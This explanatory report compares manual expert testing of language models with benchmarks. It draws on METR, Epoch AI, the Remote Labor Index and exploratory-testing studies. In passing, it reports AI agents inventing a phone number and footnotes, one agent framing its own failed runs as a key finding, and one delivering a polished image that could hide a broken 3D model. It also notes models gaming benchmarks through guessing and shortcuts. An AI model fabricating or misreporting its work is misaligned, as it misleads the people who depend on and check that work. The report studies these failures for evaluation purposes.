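# Testing frontier language models by hand: how long expert evaluation is done, what it finds that benchmarks miss, and how far it can be trusted

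## What testing by hand is, and what benchmarks leave out

Most published scores for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators run identically on every model and score automatically. In sustained manual testing, skilled people instead spend many hours using a model or judging its work, and they can change what they try based on what they see. The two methods can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model.

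SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the research group METR, examined whether the people who run those projects would accept the patches too. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told whether a person or a machine had written each one. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR corrected for inconsistency in their reviews.

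That correction is large. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scored 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores; before it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some patches over style and project conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

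METR interprets the result narrowly because each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which a human contributor would have, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). *SecProbe* (2026), a newer evaluation of AI repairs to security holes, found a smaller gap. A security expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete, but reviewed only those whose two automated ratings, each out of 100, differed by more than 20 points, so 8% is probably a minimum.

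### Who sets the task, who works with the model, who grades

In every evaluation, a person or a machine has to set the task, work with the model, and grade the output. METR left the first two jobs as they were in the benchmark and had people do the grading. Other evaluations replace human graders with a machine. OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of long professional tasks, for expert reviewers to grade. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that GDPval results commonly come from GDPval-AA, a version graded by an LLM judge (a language model that grades model output).

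| Kind of evaluation | Sets the task | Works with the model | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | People or a language model, in advance | A program | A program or an LLM judge |
| Expert grading | People, in advance | A program | Experts |
| Exploratory testing | The tester, during the session | The tester | The tester |
| Open-world evaluation | Researchers | Mostly nobody; people step in at obstacles | People who read the transcript |
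| Trial with users | Researchers | Recruited users | Experts, the users or an LLM judge |

Open-world evaluation gives a long, messy, real-world task to an agent, which is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. The agent makes one run or a few, and people then closely read the transcript, the full record of prompts, replies, tool calls and results. Kapoor and colleagues put this at the far end of a scale that starts with single questions and answers, then runs through open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, and agent benchmarks whose transcripts somebody studies. They consider how real the setting is, how long the task takes, how few tasks there are, whether people may help, and whether the verdict rests on the transcript or on an average. They classify by the overall pattern, so they count an agent's attempt to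 play Pokémon as open-world even though it ran inside a closed environment.

Trials with users often combine human participants with automated grading. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), participants worked with a model on small tasks such as producing an image or inventing an acronym. GPT-5 then graded each submission against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Machines can also do all three jobs. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, had a language model rewrite programming problems to suit an imagined user, ran two models on the results, and had LLM judges choose the better answer from that user's point of view. The task-setter can evidently matter as much as the grader. For an imagined beginner, one model's win rate over the other rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the personalised ones, but was only 6% after a neutral rewording.

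### What makes testing sustained

Itzhak and colleagues were imitating vibe-testing, in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge it by their own criteria. Of the 51 volunteers who answered their survey, 82% had done this, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores would suggest. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all used AI daily, so the percentages do not apply to users in general. The survey also cannot show whether the volunteers' impressions or the benchmark scores were right.

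Sustained manual testing gives the tester the same freedom to change both the task and the criteria, and more time to find faults. Some faults appear only late in a long task, and others are rare enough that an afternoon's use will probably miss them.

The extra time is of little use unless the tester also adapts. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an app, it made up a phone number for an official form. A program running a fixed test would go on to the next item after an error like this, but a tester can check whether the agent will also make up an address, or whether it asks for help when the instructions are worded differently. Experts who only grade finished work can adapt less, but they can still notice a fault that nobody wrote a test for and look for it in the next piece.

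A tester who keeps notes can also connect errors across sessions, for example by recognising in the third week an error from the first. The tester can then turn it into a failure type, which is a named, defined pattern of error that different readers can recognise in new transcripts. Without notes, even a hundred hours of use leaves only separate impressions. The aim is coverage, the share of the model's real failure types that testing has found. Testers can only estimate coverage, because nobody has the complete list.

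### How a score can come out too high or too low

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks are weak because of the kind of task they require. Evaluators who want to run hundreds of tasks on every new model need tasks that are short, cheap to run, precisely specified and automatically graded. Such tasks are also easy to optimise for, and scores on them can overstate or understate a model's ability.

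Benchmark scores come out too high because developers can train on whatever an evaluator can specify. Developers now train models on large numbers of automatically checked tasks, and some software platforms are used for both training and evaluation. The training tasks may closely resemble the test questions even if the developer never uses the questions themselves. Optimising for a score can also make a model worse at the real job. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medical multiple-choice questions, where a model scores higher by always guessing, but guessing does harm when a doctor relies on the answer. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work, such as vague instructions and unexpected events.

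Benchmark scores also come out too low for mundane reasons. An agent that can do a task may still fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out robots. A person could solve it in seconds, but nobody will sit beside hundreds of benchmark runs to do so. Money is another limit. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, and no evaluator can afford to repeat that hundreds of times.

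The program that manages a model's prompts and tools, called a harness, also affects its score. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert cites a game-like environment in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a hand-crafted harness. Which figure reflects the model's ability is debatable, since a hand-crafted harness may contain some of its author's understanding of the game. Time limits have a smaller effect. Allowing three to five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points.

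A single benchmark can contain both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The audit came after the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers judged insufficient checking to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in a parallel review done mostly by AI agents. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

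The argument that benchmark scores are too low depends partly on what one wants to know. Kapoor and colleagues care most about the upper limit, meaning what an agent can do with a generous budget and some help, because what is barely possible today may soon be common. A benchmark average measures typical performance, which can differ widely from that limit. An agent that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50. A policymaker who wants early warning should look at the 92%, but a company about to put the agent in charge of its accounts needs the 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

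### Construct validity

These faults raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists have asked this about their own tests for decades. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that any benchmark is specific and finite, so a high score on one cannot establish a general ability such as "language understanding".

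One way to check is to compare tests with each other. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and should track each other more closely than they track scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from these two criteria and a statistical model in which a hidden ability accounts for what scores on different tests have in common. But agreement among benchmarks does not resolve the worry about real work, because they could all leave out the same thing.

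*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of benchmarking practice. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

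Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For scoring, 81.3% used exact matching against a stored answer, and 40.7% used no other method. Another 13.0% used human ratings at least in part, and 1.8% used only human ratings. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to.

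Bean and colleagues give an example of how a convenient source of questions can mislead. The AIME is a school mathematics contest taken without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

The review has weaknesses too. When a second expert recoded 46 of the papers, inter-rater agreement (how closely two people's independent judgments match) was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate agreement, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The sample also stops at 2024, before many current agent benchmarks existed. Finally, a test may be valid even if the paper describing it offers no evidence of validity.

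### The case for benchmarks

The most obvious advantage of benchmarks is their large samples. If a model can solve 60% of a class of problems, its score on 500 of them will have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. On 10 problems, the number a careful human tester might get through, the error is more than 15 points. Anyone can also run the same items again later on a different model. Repeat runs agree well. Lambert reports that the standard deviation between runs was between 0.25 and 1.5 points for most benchmarks of the last few years. Developers depend on this consistency when they compare two slightly different versions of a model. Benchmarks also used to be cheap to run, but a thorough run of a modern set of agent benchmarks can now cost more than $100,000.

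Open-world evaluation cannot replace any of this. Kapoor and colleagues say it cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. METR does not dispute that benchmarks are useful for comparing models.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, takes the criticisms seriously but still defends benchmarking. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be repaired, and he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The mistake was that machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians advised keeping test data private because people who can repeatedly check their work against it will end up fitting their models to it. Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*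 (2025) sets out the usual complaints about gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, yet the field still advanced. Its best-known leap came in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a public benchmark of image classification.

One possible explanation is that misusing a benchmark distorts scores more than rankings. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) deliberately adjusted models' settings on the test data, which textbooks forbid. The scores rose, often by less than other sources of noise, and the order of the models stayed essentially the same. These were small image and language tasks, a very different case from a company training on near-copies of a benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* points out that defenders of benchmarks usually defend their use as a compass, which only has to point the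 right way, while critics attack their use as a certificate of how much a model can do.

METR's finding mainly weakens the case for treating benchmark scores as proof of what a model can do, but scores also have problems as a way to compare models. In the same study, GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers varied by model, and a ranking by tests need not match a ranking by maintainers. Scores may also barely differ between frontier models. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their scores were so close that, in Lambert's account, people could tell them apart only by using them.

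Bean and colleagues offer eight recommendations, with checklists, for repairing benchmarks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, with checks for leaked answers, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Much of this needs people who read tasks and solutions one at a time, as OpenAI's engineers did, so repairing a benchmark is partly manual testing. Kapoor and colleagues note that a corrected version can take months, that many flaws are found only when a stronger model finds a shortcut, and that evaluators must rerun older models after each correction or lose the comparison over time.

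## Choosing the tasks, the testers and the standard to pass

Before the first session, people who test a model by hand have to make several decisions that can spoil the test if made badly. They must decide what claim they are testing, which tasks bear on it, who will judge the work, how good the work must be, and under what conditions the model will produce it.

Two projects illustrate these decisions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work three times in 2026. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), its researcher Anson Ho describes trying in February to hand three Epoch tasks, mostly from his own work, over to AI agents. A larger test followed in October and an update in November. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October test. The second project, the Remote Labor Index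 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives agents 240 freelance projects that professionals have already completed, and people judge whether a client would accept the agents' versions.

### The claim

Ho wanted to know how close AI was to taking his job. No short test can settle that, so he tested whether an agent could do each of three tasks well enough that he would use the result. He argues that an agent that passed all three would not necessarily replace him, because his work would shift to whatever agents still did badly. For example, if an AI wrote good questions for Epoch's podcast, the hard part would become asking follow-up questions during the recording.

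Evaluators should also specify whether their claim is about a model working alone. Both projects are mainly about automation, where nobody finishes the model's work. A company that wants to know whether a model saves its staff time needs a different test, because a draft that fails as a finished product may still be a useful start.

Testers can also begin without a claim to test and look for whatever goes wrong. This suits a new model whose faults nobody knows yet, but it produces a list of faults, not a success rate. If testers publish a rate without saying what it measures, readers will guess. In October the leading models met 65% of Epoch's criteria, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading that as 65% of the way to automation.

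### Where the tasks come from

Ho asked agents to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, to write a newsletter article from survey data, and to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. He chose these tasks because they mattered in his work and he expected them to be hard for AI. The October test had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

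Mazeika and colleagues drew their tasks from a wider range of work. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and excluded those that need physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 in 23 categories. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours.

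Real work is useful for testing because somebody needed it and a person has shown it can be done, but it still has to be tidied up first. Mazeika and colleagues made sure every brief was complete and put it into a standard form, which removes some of the vagueness a freelancer would normally have to deal with.

Another approach, taken by OpenAI's GDPval, is to sample tasks from a wide range of occupations. It has 1,320 tasks, and each takes an expert about seven hours. Ho estimates that the experts' time alone would cost around $700,000 at $75 an hour, and the whole benchmark probably cost millions. His own test took 30 to 60 minutes per task, and he suggests that people in other professions try the same with three tasks they do regularly.

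In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reject sampling tasks by share of the economy. They think evaluators should concentrate on the fields where the best models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design and quantitative trading, and none in government or real estate. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but finished well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. The two tests differ in more than their choice of tasks, but a claim that one model is "the best" means little unless readers know which tasks were used.

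Tasks that take people longer are not necessarily harder for AI agents. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that agents were no less successful on Remote Labor Index tasks that had taken humans longer. The agents still could not do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

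Both projects also removed tasks that were too easy. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because models could already do much of it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing easy tasks saves graders' time, but it means that neither project's score is the share of a job that AI can do. A model that can do only the easier half of a job would score 50% on the whole job, but 0% if testers removed that half. Testers who drop tasks should name them, as Epoch did, and keep them for comparisons with later models.

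A task taken from past work may also have its answer online. The code for the economic model's website was private, but Ho's article was already published, so he had to ask Claude not to look at it. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private.

### Who judges the work

Ho could judge the agents' work quickly because he had done the writing and publishing himself and could compare the website with the original built by Epoch's web developers. The rebuilt website worked and looked good, and would probably have impressed a casual visitor. But Ho saw that its forecasts of economic growth differed greatly from those of the original model and that a feature for comparing scenarios was missing. On the publishing task, OpenAI's browser agent ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes.

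Such specialists are scarce and expensive. The Remote Labor Index uses trained workers alongside subject experts, who view everything in a custom web viewer that opens dozens of file formats. In 2025 they spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging each agent's version of a project. That was usually enough because many of the faults were obvious. In 17.6% of cases the agent had delivered corrupted files, and in 35.7% the work was incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

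Mazeika and colleagues expect that as AI work improves, evaluating it will require more experienced judges and more time. A case from the July 2026 round suggests they are right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was malformed, but GPT-5.5 also delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a judge who looked only at that picture would have missed the flaw.

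The person running the model also needs some skill with AI. Ho uses AI heavily, but he says other people get more out of agents than he does, and he limited his effort to what he would spend in normal work. His results therefore show what a busy researcher could get from these agents in early 2026, and a more practised user might have done better. A very skilled tester, on the other hand, may get results that ordinary staff can't reproduce.

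### The standard to pass

Ho's standard is whether he would use the output. This is simple and strict, but nobody else can apply it. The October test replaced it with rubrics listing the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

On the Remote Labor Index, three judges independently compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and ask whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Each judge rates the agent's work as unacceptable or worse than the professional's, as good, or better. The last two ratings count as a pass, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

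Few kinds of office work have a single number that measures quality, but when a task does, testers can avoid matters of taste. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a task, in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent research paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

The level of the standard matters as much as its form. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November update, none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. A company that normally buys such analyses from contractors might reasonably count this as a pass.

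#### Why 65% can still be a rejected piece of work

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October test, meeting an average of 65% of rubric items. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

One reason is that a single serious error can make the rest of a report useless. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was studying too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report like this could earn points for clear charts, a sensible structure and correct references even though its main conclusion was wrong.

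Rubric items also differ in difficulty. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, so the missing 35% may be much harder to achieve than the first 65%. A reviewer also has to check all of the work, because they don't know which third of it is bad. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds on an article it had written, and still thought he would be better off rewriting it from scratch.

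Testers should report the number of tasks passed as well as the average score, because models with the same average can pass very different numbers of tasks. A model that averages 65% could take over most of the work if it met every item on 65% of the tasks and none on the others, but none of the work if it met 65% of the items on every task.

#### Rubric or overall verdict

Mazeika and colleagues also tried rubrics but had the opposite problem, because in early trials some work, especially design work, met its rubric and still fell short of professional standards. They switched to asking judges for an overall verdict with a written justification. This is faster, because judges can stop as soon as they find a fault that makes the work unusable.

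However, a pass-or-fail verdict gives little information. In 2025 every agent failed more than 97% of the projects, and the best and worst agents were only about four passes apart. To see smaller differences, the judges also compared pairs of agents and chose the one that had come closer to finishing the project. Mazeika and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings, like those used in chess, and set the human professionals' rating at 1,000. The best agent, Manus, scored 509 and the weakest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 411. A rubric would give more detail about what each agent got wrong, so the choice between a verdict and a rubric depends on whether the tester wants to know if the work is acceptable or how to improve it.

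#### Writing the standard first

Testers should write down the standard before they see any of the output that will count. Otherwise a judge may forgive a missing section because the report is fluent, or invent a new requirement because its style is irritating. Ho also recorded forecasts, which make it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. He gave even odds that AI would manage the website by late 2027, the publishing by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029.

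A standard written entirely in advance will miss problems that nobody thought of, though. Mazeika and colleagues found the weakness of their rubrics only by using them, and they kept revising the judges' instructions until independent verdicts on a sample of projects agreed at least 85% of the time. A sensible compromise is to try a draft standard on practice outputs, revise it, and then keep it fixed for the actual test. If a new kind of fault appears later, the testers can describe it in their notes without changing the score.

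Judges can also start to expect perfection. To prevent this, the judges' training for the Remote Labor Index includes a "zone of acceptable error". If the professional's work has a small flaw or lacks something inessential, the judges must forgive the same fault in the agent's work.

### Model version, tools, budget and attempts

The name of a model or product does not fully identify what was tested, because the version and the tools can differ. Manus produced most of its work for the Remote Labor Index in June 2025 and some in September, so its score may cover more than one version. GPT-5 passed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. The first score is about double the second, though the difference is only about two projects.

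In Epoch's October test, each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Ho had been less strict in February. When Claude's browser extension failed to copy an article, he restarted it, then gave up and switched to ChatGPT Atlas, which started working on its second try. Retrying and switching tools like this is a good way to find out what agents can do, but it doesn't give a success rate, because Ho didn't fix the number of attempts in advance.

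Ho allowed feedback on the article because he gets comments from colleagues on his own drafts. Forbidding help makes models easier to compare, but can make the test unrealistically hard. The agents in the Remote Labor Index were told not to ask questions, whereas a freelancer with a confusing brief could write to the client. If testers allow help, they need to set the amount, because the score will partly reflect the helper's skill.

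Budgets matter most when comparing scores from different dates. In 2025 the agents in the Remote Labor Index spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30, and sessions in the computer-use setup ended after an hour by default. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where a task needed one, and more than 30 professional programs. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 because of its higher prices. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

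| Date | Best agent on the Remote Labor Index | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The increase over thirteen months is very large, but the early part reflects both better models and a better setup. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results and plans to study the effect of budgets more carefully. Until it does, nobody can say how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% the 2025 models would have achieved with the 2026 setup.

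Testers should also decide in advance how to score tasks that a model never attempts. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls interrupted the evaluation of Claude Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. The model had passed 16.1% of those, and would have scored 14.6% if the missing projects counted as failures. The choice made little difference in this case, but it would matter more if the missing tasks were unusually hard or if two models had similar scores.

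### How far to trust the two designs

In Epoch AI's November update, two models with similar benchmark results performed very differently on Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 has a record score of 174 on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On Epoch's own work, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2.

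Part of the explanation may be that a single index hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous versions of the two models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, overall scores of 166 and 164. GPT-6 Astra led because of mathematics and trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch's tasks include building data tools but no advanced mathematics. They also require judgment about what to measure and what to leave out, which benchmarks rarely test.

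But Epoch has few tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, two of them could produce a gap of about 18 points if one model met every item in them and the other met none. The gap may be real, but a different choice of tasks could have made it much smaller.

Epoch's results also depend on one employer's taste. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic in Epoch's style, it crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart. A publication for financial traders might have preferred the fuller version. This isn't a problem for Epoch, because it wants to know what AI can do for Epoch, and its staff know the house standard well. For other employers, the method is more likely to be useful than the percentages.

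The Remote Labor Index is much broader, but the clients who paid for the work never see the agents' versions, so judges have to imagine what a reasonable client would accept. The judges also know which version is the professional's, because they use it as the reference, and their training covers common AI failures. Someone who has just learned to look for robotic voice-overs and unreadable text may check the agent's work more closely than the human's. At Epoch, judges could also have a personal reason to be strict, because they are testing whether a model can do their own organisation's jobs.

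Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every case in which an agent had passed. Two of them also rejudged 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found none that the judges had wrongly failed, which gives a statistical upper bound of 5.8% on the rate of such mistakes. This check would catch careless judging, but not a bias that the two researchers shared with the judges.

The study also has no human score to compare with the agents' scores. The professional's version passes by definition, because Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects where it met the brief. In METR's study, by contrast, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. A second freelancer working from the same brief would presumably fail sometimes too, so a score of 41.3% may be closer to ordinary professional performance than it seems.

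The researchers could address both problems by commissioning a second professional version of some projects and mixing these versions, unlabelled, with the agents' work. At the average price of $633 per project, doing this for one project in ten would cost about $15,000.

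## Running long test sessions

As testers work with a model, they have to keep a record that other people can check. A tester who reports that a chatbot "got worse after a few weeks" may be right, but nobody can use the remark as evidence without knowing what the tester tried and how often the model failed. Software testers dealt with the same problem more than twenty years ago, and much of their method also works for language models.

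### Charters, sessions and debriefs

In scripted software testing, testers write test cases in advance, each with steps and an expected result, and then carry them out. In exploratory testing, they devise each test based on the results of earlier ones. A benchmark is close to scripted testing, while sustained manual testing is mostly exploratory. Teams can also mix the two. In *Exploratory Testing* (2017), testers at four Swedish companies rewrote an existing test case at several levels of exploration and discussed which level suited their work.

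Exploratory testing is hard to supervise because there is no list of tests to tick off. In *Session-Based Test Management*, Bach (2000) describes the system that he and his brother James devised while leading an exploratory team for a demanding client. He needed to know every day what the team had tested and found. Some testers gave him detailed notes, and others said little more than that they had tested things.

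The brothers divided the work into sessions. A session is a block of testing, usually about 90 minutes long, uninterrupted by email, meetings or phone calls. Each session has a charter, a short statement of what the tester is examining or looking for. One of Bach's charters was to analyse the View menu of a mapping program and report on areas of risk. At the end, the tester must produce a written report, called a session sheet, that somebody else can examine.

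The sheet lists the charter, the tester, the starting time, any data files, and free-form notes on what the tester tried. It separates bugs from issues, which are questions about the testing itself. In the mapping session, Bach recorded as a bug that the program asked for a CD already in the drive, and as an issue that he didn't know which details should appear at each zoom level. The distinction is also useful in testing language models, because a tester often can't tell at first whether an odd answer is wrong.

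Testers also estimate how they divided their time between testing, investigating bugs and setting up. The estimates are rough (in Bach's printed example they add up to 110%), and a program rescales them so that the team can combine its sheets.

A tester who unexpectedly finds something important may abandon the charter to investigate. If the investigation takes up nearly the whole session, Bach's rule is to rewrite the charter to fit what the tester did and save the original for another session. This works well for finding bugs, but when the aim is evidence about a model, testers should also keep the original charter on the sheet, so that readers can see which faults the testers were looking for and which they found by accident.

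After the session, the test manager goes through the sheet with the tester to discuss what happened, what the session achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how the tester feels about it. When Bach's team once tried dropping these debriefs, the session sheets became poor and the statistics meaningless. This is only one team's experience. Bach also admits that the method gives the manager a lot of work and that a smooth-talking tester could still mislead the manager.

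According to the team's figures, testers spent about 61% of their working time over two months on things other than test sessions. Someone who reports 100 hours "with" a model could therefore mean 100 hours of testing or closer to 40.

### What happened when researchers compared the two methods

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007), in *Defect Detection Efficiency*, ran a controlled experiment with 79 software engineering students. Each student tested the text editor jEdit in two 90-minute sessions, one exploratory and one scripted, on different sets of features. The editor contained its own bugs and some that the researchers had planted. The students found slightly more bugs in the exploratory sessions, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.088). They had also spent about seven hours writing the scripts beforehand.

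Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and no time limit. The students found slightly more bugs with scripts than by exploring, but again the difference could be chance (p = 0.093). They also filed more false reports with scripts, an average of 2.90 each compared with 1.84. A false report was a duplicate, described a bug that didn't exist, or made no sense to the researchers.

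For *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014), Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues recruited 24 professionals and 46 students. Each person did either exploratory or scripted testing for 90 minutes, and the scripted testers had to write their test cases in that time. Exploratory testers found more than four times as many bugs as scripted testers.

| Experiment | Testers | Bugs per tester, exploratory | Bugs per tester, scripted | Hours per tester, exploratory | Hours per tester, scripted (with writing) |
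|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itkonen and colleagues, 2007 | 79, using both methods | 7.04 | 6.37 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013 | 51, using both methods | 5.47 | 6.06 | 4.6 | 19.5 |
| Afzal and colleagues, 2014 | 70, half using each method | 8.34 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The large gap in the last experiment probably comes from the time limit, as Afzal and colleagues themselves suggest. Testers who had to write their scripts within the same 90 minutes had little time left to run them. When students wrote their scripts beforehand, the two methods found about the same number of bugs. Exploratory testing therefore saves preparation, which matters most when a product is new or the deadline is short. None of the experiments measured the main benefit of a script, which is that a team can rerun it on every later version.

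In the 2014 experiment, 35% of the bugs that exploratory testers found appear only when someone combines two or more inputs, compared with 21% for scripted testers. The figures on false reports are less useful because they are inconsistent. Afzal and colleagues give totals of 27 for exploratory testing and 44 for scripted testing, but their separate figures for students and professionals add up to 44 for each method.

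In the 2013 experiment, students who spent more hours on exploratory testing did not tend to find more bugs. The correlation between hours and bugs found was 0.025, compared with 0.446 for hours spent running scripts. The students reported their own hours and tested only a small part of a text editor, so longer exploration might find more bugs in a bigger product. They also said that keeping a log was one of the difficulties of exploratory testing, which is a reason to choose a format for the notes before starting.

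All of this evidence comes from testing a text editor, so the ratios are not a forecast of how many faults a person will find in a language model.

### Adapting the session to a language model

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developer may replace it between sessions. The session sheet should therefore record the exact model version, the settings, the tools and any standing instructions. Testers should also save the full transcript, because notes leave out whatever seemed unimportant at the time.

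Testers should record whether each conversation was new. Ninety minutes of testing might consist of six short conversations or continue one that began a week earlier, and everything already said in a long conversation can affect the model's next answer.

Suppose the charter is to find out whether a model keeps to a word limit after the user has changed the subject several times. When the model breaks the limit, the tester should save the exchange, repeat it in several fresh conversations, and record how many fail. A few clean repeats don't prove that the first failure was a fluke, because a fault that occurs in one run out of five has a 33% chance of not appearing in five repeats.

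A single agent run can last for days, and the tester may do little except watch. Most of the human work is then preparing the run, deciding when to help and reading the transcript afterwards.

### An agent publishes an app

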